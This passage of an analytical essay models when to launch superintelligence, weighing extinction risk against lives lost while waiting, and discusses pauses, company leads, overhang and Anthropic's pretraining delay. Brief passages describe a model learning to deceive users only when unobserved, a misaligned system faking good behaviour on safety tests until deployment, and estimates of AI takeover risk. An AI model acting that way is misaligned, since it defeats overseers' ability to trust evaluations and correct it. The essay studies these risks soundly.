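which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. Nearly all of this comes from the assumed medical miracle. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the threshold would be 33 per cent. That is still a startling amount of risk to accept for 20 more years of life, and it follows directly from treating every expected year of life as equally valuable.

### A formula for the launch date

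The next model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, and let m₁ be the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The risk again starts at p₀ and falls at the rate r. A launch at time t then gives a person alive today an expected

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

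more years of life. The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years she would then expect. The best launch time is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, she does best with an immediate launch.

In terms of risk, the formula means that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). Binder's threshold was h / (h + r). Since m₁ is tiny, the two are almost the same, except that m₀, the yearly chance that a person dies, replaces h, the yearly chance that humanity dies out. With the earlier curve, where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch in the person-affecting model is after about 9 years, when the risk is 19 per cent.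 Binder's formula also gives about 9 years if h is 2.5 per cent.

The table shows how each launch date on this curve would affect humanity and people alive now. The later dates are the best ones under the person-affecting model and under Binder's model with background risks of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

| Launch | Risk at launch | Chance of a good future if h = 0.1% | Chance of a good future if h = 1% | Expected further years of life for people alive now |
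|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 50% | 700 |
| After 9.4 years | 19% | 81% | 74% | 910 |
| After 16.6 years | 9% | 90% | 77% | 857 |
| After 37.7 years | 1% | 95% | 68% | 565 |

If the background risk is 0.1 per cent, waiting 38 years instead of 9 raises humanity's chance of a good future by 14 percentage points. But people alive now would lose more than a third of the years they could otherwise expect, because many would die before the launch. The interests of humanity and of people alive now conflict much less if the background risk is 1 per cent. A 38-year wait would then be worse than a 9-year wait for humanity too. Launching now is the worst choice in the table for humanity, and people alive now would also do much better to wait 9 years.

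### How robust is the nine-year answer?

The best wait is longest when safety progress is moderately fast. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, people alive now should launch immediately, because ten years of waiting would reduce the risk only to 45 per cent, while 22 per cent of them would die at the model's death rate. If the risk falls by 7 or 8 per cent a year, they should wait nearly 10 years. If it falls by 50 per cent a year, they should wait only about 4 years, because by then the risk is down to 3 per cent.

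Waits are much longer when the initial risk is very high. Bostrom's table lists a wait of 35.5 years for an initial risk of 99 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year. It lists 14.3 years for an initial risk of 95 per cent, but this seems to be a misprint. A commenter on the online version recalculated the entry and got about 31.4 years, which matches the formula.

He then adds discounting and quality of life to the model. If people discount future years by 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, compared with 18 for a life expectancy of 40. A successful launch then less than doubles the value of the life people have left, so they have more to lose from a bad launch relative to what they could gain. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the gain is larger and the best date moves earlier. Discounting can even favour an earlier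 launch when the improvement in quality is large enough, because impatient people don't want to wait for it.

People may also value extra years less when they already have many. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, although the expected number of years is the same either way. Bostrom models this caution with a curved utility function, with the curvature taken from studies in health economics. The table shows his results for an initial risk of 50 per cent, and each row adds a complication to the one above it.

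| Model | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years worth less to the long-lived | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

If safety progress is fairly fast, the best wait before launch stays between 3 and 12 years whatever one assumes about discounting or quality of life. It swings between no wait and 29 years as those assumptions change if progress is slow. The advice is therefore least reliable when safety progress is slow, as pessimists about alignment think it is.

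The model's death rate is also too high for the near future. The model converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5 per cent annual chance of death at every age. At that rate, 22 per cent of the people now alive would die within ten years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 8 per cent of the world's population in ten years, which matches Barnett's figure. Most people now alive will die later, when they are old. If the death rate stayed at its present level of about 0.8 per cent a year, the formula would give a best wait of about 20 years instead of the published 9. That is too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. On this curve, the best date for people now alive is therefore between 9 and 20 years away.

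An average also hides large differences between people. On the same curve, someone with 8 years left to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would usually favour an earlier date. This holds only if the worst-off receive the new medicine. One commenter objected that the calculations assume that everyone would live longer, although rich people or countries might keep the treatments to themselves.

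### Before and after AGI exists

In the models so far, safety progress is equally fast every year. A fuller model separates the time before AGI exists from the pause after it, when researchers can study the real system. In one version, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, then at 25 per cent for a year, at 5 per cent for five years and at 2 per cent from then on. If AGI were available today with a 50 per cent risk, the risk would be 35 per cent after 0.3 years, 26 per cent after 1.3 years and 20 per cent after 6.3 years. The best time to launch in Bostrom's model, with all the complications in the last row of the table above, is after 1.3 years. From then on, safety improves too slowly to justify more deaths from ordinary causes.

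The results are more controversial when people can also speed up the arrival of AGI. Suppose AGI is five years away by default, and safety research reduces the risk by 5 per cent a year until then. With an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best choice in the model is to get AGI immediately, if that were possible, and launch it after the same pause of 1.3 years. Recalculating the risk gives 26 per cent for this path, compared with 20 per cent for following the default path and then pausing, which would mean launching five years later, in 6.3 years. The model still favours the earlier launch, despite the extra 6 percentage points of risk that everyone dies, because it would save many people who would otherwise die before the later launch and would bring the better life sooner.

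The recommendation reverses when the initial risk is higher. At 80 per cent, it is best to let the five years pass and then pause for 2.2 years. Someone unsure whether the risk is 50 or 80 per cent therefore doesn't know whether to speed AGI up as much as possible or leave its arrival date alone. The model's rates of safety progress are guesses too. If most of the rapid gains after AGI were an illusion, there would be much less reason to hurry towards them.

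Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means reaching AGI capability quickly, then being ready to slow down before full deployment. He warns that nobody can directly set the arrival date, so the models don't support any particular policy by themselves.

### Letting tests decide

All these models assume that people know the risk. In reality, a company with a finished AGI would not know whether the system's chance of killing everyone was 5 or 95 per cent. Bostrom therefore adds a version in which the initial risk, when the AGI is finished, is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. Researchers test the system each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, and it fails the test with a probability equal to its actual risk.

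A system with a 90 per cent risk passes such a test one time in ten, and a system with a 10 per cent risk passes nine times in ten. One pass therefore multiplies the odds that a system is the safer one rather than the dangerous one by nine. The tests are much worse at telling a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk, since both systems usually pass, so they can't show that a fairly good system is good enough.

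The best policy is then a rule for responding to the test results rather than a fixed launch date. In one scenario where AGI is available today, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 per cent. In another, where safety research goes faster in the later years of the pause, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15 to 17 per cent. The wait is shorter in this scenario because people can launch early when the system keeps passing.

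The tests help only if developers respond to bad results, as Bostrom notes. The model also assumes that a system can't pass by faking good behaviour. A misaligned superintelligence might recognise a test and behave well until its developers deployed it, so repeated passes would be much weaker evidence of safety than in the model.

### When faster growth lowers risk

Binder treats the background risk h as fixed, but it depends partly on how rich and technologically advanced the world is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, in the December 2025 version of their paper, criticise models in which a world without progress is perfectly safe, because stopping progress leaves humanity exposed to any dangerous technologies that already exist. They describe two ways faster development can reduce the total risk over time. It can bring forward technical solutions, such as vaccines that arrive before the next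 engineered virus. It also makes people richer and so willing to pay more for safety.

The second mechanism resembles the environmental Kuznets curve, the idea that pollution rises as a country industrialises and then falls once its people can afford to clean up. Another television does little for someone who already has three, but staying alive is as valuable to her as ever. Society should therefore spend a larger share of its income on safety as it gets richer. Aschenbrenner's earlier 2020 version, as Bostrom summarises it, describes a "time of perils" in which humanity can already build doomsday weapons but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth shortens this period, even if the risk in each year is higher.

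Suppose the dangerous period lasts 100 years and carries a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year. The total risk is then about 18 per cent. If the whole economy develops twice as fast and the annual risk depends only on the level of development, humanity gets through the period in 50 years and the total risk falls to under 10 per cent. This is why the safest growth rate in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model can be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases both wealth and safety.

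This example includes only state risk. Suppose that the period ends with the invention of superintelligence, which has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. If this chance is the same at any speed, faster growth still reduces the total risk, but by less. Doubling the speed raises the chance of surviving the state risk from about 82 to 90 per cent. But if hurrying makes the invention more dangerous, the total risk increases when the chance of surviving the invention falls by more than about a tenth, for example from 90 to 80 per cent.

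The argument also concerns growth that speeds up all sectors evenly. A policy that accelerates only AI wouldn't make vaccines or safer institutions arrive sooner unless AI produced them. So the model gives some reason to fear general stagnation, but much less reason to put more money into the AI race.

In a model published in 2024, the economist Charles Jones treats AI itself as a source of state risk. A planner who wants to maximise total wellbeing chooses how long to run AI, which speeds up economic growth but carries the same chance of extinction each year it runs. According to Bostrom's summary, the best length of time depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If extra wealth soon stops improving people's lives, almost no amount of growth is worth a chance of extinction. The planner accepts much more total risk if AI also reduces death rates, because it then offers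 longer lives as well as more goods. In the surgery model too, the prospect of living for centuries has much more influence than the prospect of being rich.

### Who is missing from the surgery model?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom attacks Bostrom's 2026 paper for counting only people alive now. Bostrom's earlier work, including *Astronomical Waste*, made the enormous number of future people central to the study of existential risk, but the 2026 paper leaves them for later. Haggstrom objects that the paper still argues for speed, while its stated limits let Bostrom easily disown that conclusion.

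In the discussion below the online version, Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He said it might be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out its implications separately, as his earlier papers did for the impersonal view. This is a fair defence, and the paper's conclusions repeat the restriction to the person-affecting view in the same paragraph as the surgery analogy. But Bostrom conceded that people may well quote the paper loosely, as a general argument for speed.

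Even a little concern for future people greatly delays the best launch date. One commenter added this concern to the basic formula by supposing that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy to make the future safer. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, a purely self-interested person should launch after 8 months, with a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Someone willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years, which would reduce their life expectancy to about 1,008 years and the risk at launch from about 19 to 6 per cent. The model's case for launching early therefore depends on people caring almost nothing about anyone born later.

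Haggstrom also doubts that the model represents what people now alive want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. That is a guess about public opinion, but many people do want their grandchildren to live in a familiar world, or don't want to live for centuries. Bostrom accepts that people care about others, but argues that older people's concern for their grandchildren, which favours waiting, may roughly balance younger people's concern for their grandparents, which favours speed. This leaves out descendants who don't exist yet, and concern for grandparents doesn't offset the wish that humanity should continue.

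Haggstrom also complains that the paper never mentions consent. He admits that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches a superintelligence. Another commenter made a similar point about the surgery analogy, in which a planner seems to decide for the patient. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to analyse the options for her. That is true, but the analogy is still imperfect, because a patient who accepts a dangerous operation risks her own life, while a company that launches a superintelligence risks the lives of billions who may have refused.

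### Does the model accept killing 97 per cent of people?

Haggstrom is also alarmed that the paper sometimes recommends an immediate launch at a risk of 95 per cent. In the basic formula, the simplest version of the model, this happens only under the extreme assumption that safety research makes no progress, so waiting can't help. If the risk falls by even 0.1 per cent a year, the best choice is to wait 17 years. With a discount rate of 3 per cent and no safety progress, the best choice in the model is never to launch at that risk.

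A commenter on Bostrom's paper found a more serious problem in a footnote, which says that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the simple model, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is therefore as good as the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with very long lives for the rest. Most people would find the second option horrifying, but anyone who cares about future generations should find the first worse, because the second leaves survivors who could have children and rebuild.

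Bostrom replied that the 97 per cent threshold only marks the point at which life expectancy stops rising. He didn't mean that such a risk would be acceptable, and his later models include considerations that the first one ignores. He added that killing a random group of people may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

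The commenter replied that the later models justify the same kind of deal at a lower risk. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch under the basic timing formula is when it is still 32 per cent. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and letting progress continue is also less helpful than it looks, because a company that knowingly launches a system with a 32 per cent chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting progress continue. The objection shows that maximising life expectancy leaves out something most people care about, even if the arithmetic is right, and any single number for an acceptable risk leaves out the same thing.

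### Could medicine extend life without superintelligence?

The surgery is attractive only because the patient will otherwise die. If ordinary medicine could slow ageing, far fewer people would die while waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than 10 years does now. A smaller medical advance that halved the death rate would increase the best wait from about 9 to 15 years, assuming a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year.

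One commenter complained that the paper models safety progress in great detail, with several phases and many rates, but never estimates how likely this is, although it is the development that could change the paper's advice most. Other readers mentioned cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology will revive them. If it worked, someone who died during a long wait for superintelligence might still receive all its benefits.

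Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best wait. He thinks there is at least a somewhat decent chance that current cryonics methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them. Longevity medicine would be easier to spread, but progress has been slow, and he gave no probability for a breakthrough. He suggested that AI short of full AGI might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause late. He also mentioned that war, a pandemic or a breakdown of order could kill many people during a long wait, even if humanity later recovered.

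The complaint seems right. Someone who thinks AI short of superintelligence is likely to bring a breakthrough in ageing within 20 years should want to wait considerably longer than the main tables suggest. The models can include this belief by lowering the death rate, but they can't show whether it is true.

### The rate of safety progress

In all these timing models, the best date depends on how quickly the risk of a launch falls. McAleese assumes one percentage point a year, Binder's formula uses the slope of the risk curve, and the person-affecting formula uses r. None of the three explains where this rate comes from or what people would have to do during the wait to achieve it. Two pauses of the same length would have different values of r if safety researchers lost their funding in one and doubled in number in the other.

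Missing the best launch date by a few years makes little difference in these models. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best launch, after 9 years, gives people alive now a life expectancy of about 910 years. Launching after 5 or 15 years gives them about 875. In Binder's model with a background risk of 0.1 per cent, launching ten years before or after the best date lowers the chance of a good future by less than one percentage point. If the risk in the first example fell by 20 per cent a year instead of 10, the best launch would give people alive now about 1,060 years, a gain more than four times as large as the loss from launching after 5 or 15 years.

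## What extra time buys, and when it is worth most

In the timing models, risk falls as time passes, but in practice it falls because people use that time to run experiments, pass laws and secure their computers. Extra time is one input to that work, and we can compare it with the other inputs.

### An extra year or faster research?

Suppose the risk of launching superintelligence starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, and the launch is five years away. The table shows the effect of delaying the launch by a year, and the effect of safety research that makes the risk fall twice as fast.

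| Change | Risk at launch |
|---|---|
| None | 29.5% |
| One more year before launch | 26.6% |
| Risk falls by 20% a year instead of 10% | 16.4% |
| Both | 13.1% |

If the risk kept falling by 10 per cent a year, it would take about 5.6 more years to reach 16.4 per cent. A yearly fall of only 11.9 per cent would reduce the risk as much as the one-year delay.

These figures favour faster research, but they leave out how hard each change is to achieve. The delay removes about 3 percentage points of risk and the doubling about 13, so someone choosing between them should work on the delay if her efforts would add at least 4.5 times as much to its chance of happening. Most people would find either chance hard to estimate. A year's delay needs either the agreement of every serious competitor or a government that can impose it. Doubling the yearly fall may take far more than twice as many researchers,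 because they will try the most promising ideas first and some will have to wait for each other's results. If progress grew with the square root of the number of researchers, matching the one-year delay would take 44 per cent more researchers, and doubling the yearly fall would take four times as many.

The table also leaves out side effects. A delay postpones new medicines and exposes the world to another year of state risk. Faster safety research does neither, but a technique that makes models more reliable also makes them more profitable, which can make the next generation arrive sooner.

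### What people can do with the time

Some research has to happen in sequence, so more time helps it while more money doesn't help much. For example, a team might train a model to stop deceiving its users, then find after three months of real use that the model has learned to deceive them only when it seems unlikely to be caught. The team would then have to change the training method. Ten teams could test ten methods at once, but they would all have to wait for the results of the first round before starting the second.

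Nobody knows how many rounds alignment will take. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that the AI Futures Project doubts researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. The group thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown. If so, a delay of a few months would be useful mainly as a step towards a longer one.

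Laws and institutions also need calendar time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow, and says AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in about four years. A model can draft a bill in minutes, but legislators still have to negotiate it, and an agency then has to hire inspectors. AI labour shortens these steps much less than it shortens programming.

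Some of this work would make it possible to slow down later. In an open letter that Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, AI company employees argue that society may need "the option to buy time" and that the tools for pacing the whole frontier don't yet exist. They leave open whether anyone should use such tools once they exist. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues believe that their preferred way of pacing AI will be impossible without preparation now. For example, they want faster work on verification technology, which would let countries that distrust each other check that both are keeping an agreement.

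The public can use extra time to adapt. Software companies can repair the flaws that AI finds, and employers can retrain their staff. In *Slowing AI*, a short set of notes on when time is most valuable, Stein-Perlman expects that companies, governments and researchers will come to hold more accurate beliefs about AI and act more consistently with them. This seems plausible but far from certain, because people may also get used to a danger that hasn't hurt them yet, and AI companies may use the same years to gain political influence. Stein-Perlman thinks government action on AI isn't obviously good, but he expects it to help on average.

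Extra time also gives a developer more opportunity to make a system safe. The additional resources this requires, which researchers call the *alignment tax*, can be months of testing or computing power for monitoring. Stein-Perlman notes that nobody can spend these resources on a critical system until that system exists. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who calls the requirement a *safety tax*, treats it as varying with the systems' capability. If the tax peaks at a particular level of capability, a developer that has used up its time before reaching that level may be unable to make its system safe.

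### Why a late month may be worth more than an early one

Shortly before critical systems are deployed, safety researchers can study systems much like the ones that will be dangerous, so they waste less effort on problems that never arise. There may also be more researchers by then, and governments may be more willing to act. Stein-Perlman concludes that time in this period is, roughly speaking, more valuable than earlier time, but that the difference depends on the goal and is hard to measure.

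AI labour could make the difference very large. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a forecast connected with the AI Futures Project, tracks how much AI speeds up programming. On one estimate, the gain over unaided work doubles every 3.6 months. One of the forecasters, who partly defers to more cautious colleagues, uses 5 months. If AI makes a safety team twice as productive today and the gain doubles every 5 months, then in 20 months the team would work 17 times as fast as it could unaided. A one-month pause at that point would add 17 months' worth of unaided research, compared with 2 months' worth today.

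That example probably exaggerates the difference, because the trend is for programming, where tests can often show whether the work is right. Much alignment research is conceptual, and people must read its arguments carefully before relying on them. If a thousand AI researchers already produced more findings than their human supervisors could check, another thousand would add little.

Faster progress also makes a late delay more valuable. Suppose there is a stage at which AI can do useful safety research but people can still control it. A 3-month delay would lengthen a 12-month stage by a quarter, but if progress were twice as fast, the stage would last 6 months and the same delay would lengthen it by half. A doubling in speed is plausible. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's internal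 data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* applies this reasoning to an imaginary responsible developer called Magma. Until AI speeds up Magma's software research more than threefold, Magma should increase its models' capabilities aggressively and spend most of its safety resources on preparation: warning others about the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and building security strong enough to stop the theft of its models. It would wait until later to choose between continuing with automated safety work, seeking a long coordinated pause, and sacrificing its own position.

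The trouble with this advice is that Magma's early haste affects everyone else. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that leading the industry gives Anthropic more influence over its safety practices but also accelerates the field. If Magma gains two months on its rivals by making the whole field reach dangerous systems four months sooner, it has given up four early months to gain two late ones. That could still be a good trade if the late months are worth several times as much, but only if Magma actually stops.

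In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof raises another problem, arguing that the critical period is too uncertain for anyone to time a pause precisely. A pause that comes too early freezes progress when safety work has little leverage, and also stops people from learning when the critical period will be. The blogger therefore prefers brakes that governments can adjust, such as a limit on computing power that rises at a variable rate. But someone has to build those brakes in advance, and the same uncertainty could make a government apply them too late. Institutions are the clearest exception to the rule that extra time is worth more later, because they take a long time to prepare.

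### Spending a lead

A company can choose to slow down late only if it is still in the lead. Its *lead time* is how far ahead it is of the next developer. With a six-month lead, it can stop for nearly six months before anyone overtakes it.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts responses to AI by how much political will they need and how much lead time they provide. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation gives the world about 10 years for safety work and a slow, controlled increase in capabilities. Under Plan B, the US government secures 1 to 3 years. Plan C relies on a leading company willing to use its lead of 2 to 9 months. In Plan D, the company has little interest in the problem, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power. Greenblatt adds a Plan E, in which there is almost no dedicated effort. He estimates the risk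 of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E.

The difference can't all be credited to time, because governments that could agree on a ten-year slowdown would probably also pay for more safety research and insist on better security. Plan A therefore changes both factors in the lever comparison. Greenblatt rates Plan A as by far the safest but suggests that most efforts should go into Plans C and D. The reason seems to be feasibility, since a few people inside a company can improve how it uses several months but have little power to create a treaty.

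*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of research notes by two authors it calls Ryan and Thomas, describes how a company could use its lead under Plan C. It assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months. It proposes that the company keep increasing capabilities until its AI is just capable enough to take over AI research and safety research from people, if it can be trusted. The company should then pause, use the AI under close supervision to make that handover safe, and hand over before its lead runs out. With a six-month lead, it might pause for four months and leave two for the AIs to develop their successors carefully.

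According to the notes, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the plan, because a few months may be too short. The notes also predict that real companies will behave worse, racing past the point where they should have paused and gradually losing track of what their systems are doing. So the case for saving time until the end depends on a company keeping its promise to pause when breaking it would be most profitable.

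According to the notes, slowing down earlier is better in some situations. If people can't reliably control AI until the planned stopping point, continuing to that point is dangerous. A company with an unusually long lead has time to pause twice. Bad security is another reason to slow down earlier. If Chinese developers advance mainly by stealing American models and methods, American companies lose little of their lead by slowing down, because slower progress leaves less to steal.

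The size of a lead can therefore change. According to WPXI, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap with China at 6 to 7 months, but estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months without "drafting", or following closely behind American companies. Chinese companies can do this by training on the outputs of American models, copying methods that have already worked, or obtaining secrets from spies.

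If American companies held back each new model for six months, their followers would also wait six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead more, though ChinaTalk expects that some of it would remain. Each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before, so losing part of that power reduces the lead less than one might expect. These estimates support a longer American slowdown than subtracting the delay from the lead would suggest. They are of little use for judging competition between two American companies, where the lead may be only two or three months and the follower has plenty of chips.

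The way a government slows AI also affects the lead. In Stein-Perlman's example, a temporary ban on training runs above 10²⁵ operations would stop the leaders while companies below that limit caught up. A higher price for computing power would slow all developers about equally, and stopping the spread of ideas would mostly slow the followers. A company can use its lead only once, but a law that slows dangerous AI this year probably makes a similar law more likely next year.

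### How an early pause can shrink

Even if everyone pauses together, progress may be faster afterwards, because unused computing power or ideas can build up during the pause and allow a sudden jump. This build-up is called an *overhang*. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers a policy that restricts the computing power used for training. It argues that rapid progress will follow only if somebody suddenly lifts or evades the restriction and developers can catch up to roughly where they would otherwise have been.

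Suppose dangerous AI is four years away, and governments ban larger training runs for a year, starting one year from now. During the ban, factories continue to make chips and researchers continue to publish ideas. When the ban ends, developers use those chips and ideas to recover nine of the twelve lost months, so the ban delays dangerous AI by only three months.

Even though the ban delays dangerous systems by three months, it could reduce the total amount of useful safety research. It adds 12 months with relatively weak systems, but cuts the time from those systems to dangerous ones from 36 months to 27. If a month of research with the stronger systems is worth more than about 1.3 months with the weaker ones, the nine months lost outweigh the 12 gained. If it is worth twice as much, the ban gains 12 early months and loses the equivalent of 18.

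That result depends on the nine recovered months. Developers might recover less time if a government raised the limit gradually instead of lifting it overnight, or restricted the production of chips as well as their use. They might also be unable to skip stages, because they need the lessons from one large model before they can train the next. If they recovered nothing, the ban would delay dangerous AI by the full year, and the later stages would take as long as before. Overhang is therefore a reason to design the end of a pause carefully. It doesn't show that early pauses always fail, and a pause that doesn't end suddenly may produce no jump at all.

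Competition can limit an early delay too. Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but kept it from the public. Amodei has said the company feared starting an arms race, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. He thinks the world "probably" gained a few months before another company started the race anyway. Anthropic delayed only the release and could continue its research throughout. Nobody can observe how soon the race would have started otherwise, and his estimate doesn't cover what anyone achieved in those months.

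### When six weeks become three days

A pause in AI development can delay dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the pause. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this substantial because the leads between companies are so short, and he will extend the pause if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Yet Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay in dangerous capabilities of only 2 to 3 days, which he considers a slight underestimate.

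Models of this kind measure an AI system by its *effective compute*, which counts both the computing power used in training and how efficiently the software uses it. *How slower does takeoff go with 10× less compute* describes a simple version:

dC/dt = P × S

C is the effective compute of the best AI so far, P is the performance of the hardware used for training, and S is the efficiency of the software. Researchers raise S by finding better methods, increasingly with help from AI. Dangerous capabilities arrive when C is high enough.

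Delaying one training run leaves most of this process intact. Anthropic's researchers can still experiment with better methods in November and December, and a run that starts in January can use what they learn. The main loss is six weeks of the new model's help with research. If, for illustration, that model would make research 6 per cent faster than the existing one does, researchers would lose about 2.5 days of progress over the 42-day delay.

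Amodei seems to disagree. In a footnote reported by Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, he says that smaller-scale work continues and will recover part of the delay, but far from all of it. Both estimates could be right if they concern different dates. Anthropic's next model might be a month late while the first dangerous system, perhaps several generations later, is only a few days late. The first date matters to a competitor deciding whether it can overtake Anthropic, but the second matters more for the world's safety, unless the next model is itself dangerous.

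A shorter delay can have a larger effect if it recurs. For example, Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, and Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives the median delay each rule would cause if companies followed it throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
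|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Each generation must wait before it can help build the next, so the lost time adds up. The 14-day rule can therefore eventually cause a four-week delay, while a single six-week delay ends up setting progress back by less than half a week. The estimates for the longer rule generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. The effect of Anthropic's own rule also depends on its exemption for alignment, security and safety research. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety research.

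Restricting computing power might do much more. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models AI's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. In the model, better algorithms come from experiments that also need computing power. Since time horizon and computing power have both grown at steady rates, the model implies that halving the growth rate of computing power would also halve that of the time horizon. Fist and colleagues report that AI's software development capabilities double every 7 months. If time horizons followed that trend, a 16-fold increase would take 28 months, or 56 months if computing power grew half as fast.

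The paper acknowledges that its assumption is contestable. The assumption rules out AI rapidly improving its own software without more chips, which is the acceleration many people want to slow down. If AI researchers can make progress by thinking harder about a fixed number of experiments, limits on computing power will delay them less than the paper predicts. The contrast with the pretraining delay is still useful, because slowing the growth of a necessary input affects every later model, while postponing one training run mainly affects one model.

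The AI Futures estimate may not be reason enough to dismiss the six-week delay. On the earlier curve, where the risk is 29.5 per cent after five years, postponing the launch by 2.5 days would reduce the risk by about 0.02 percentage points, and postponing it by a full six weeks would reduce it by about 0.36. Both figures ignore what Anthropic does with its staff. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to projects that include alignment. Profile.ru adds that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and has built isolated computing environments to protect its models.

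These changes could easily matter more than the later date itself. Adding 2.5 days to five years of safety research lengthens it by less than 0.14 per cent. If moving the staff makes safety research across the industry even 0.2 per cent faster over those years, the move reduces the risk by more than the delay does. Anthropic could have moved them without postponing anything, so not all of the benefit comes from the delay. But it would have been harder to spare people from the pretraining team while a large run was starting, and better security is more useful if it is in place before there is a new model to steal.

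### Does time come first?

Some researchers want to buy time first because every other safety measure takes time. A treaty that takes three years to negotiate comes too late if superintelligence arrives in two. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risks, while people keep access to the safe AI they already use.

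This argument is strongest where a measure has no value until it is complete. Suppose a treaty's verification system will take 36 months to build, and dangerous AI will arrive in 30. Delaying AI by six months would allow the system to be ready in time. Slightly faster safety research would not, and neither would a six-week delay unless it helped to produce a longer one. Extra time can be worth much more or much less than a smooth risk curve implies.

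The reply is that a delay achieves little if nobody uses the time. If negotiators don't meet and engineers don't work on the verification system, it will be no closer to completion after the six-month delay. Even the option to act later has little value if the people who would act are no better prepared by then. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei followed his call to slow down with a warning that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". A pause is also hard to maintain when nobody can point to its benefits, especially while companies are losing revenue and patients are waiting for medicines.

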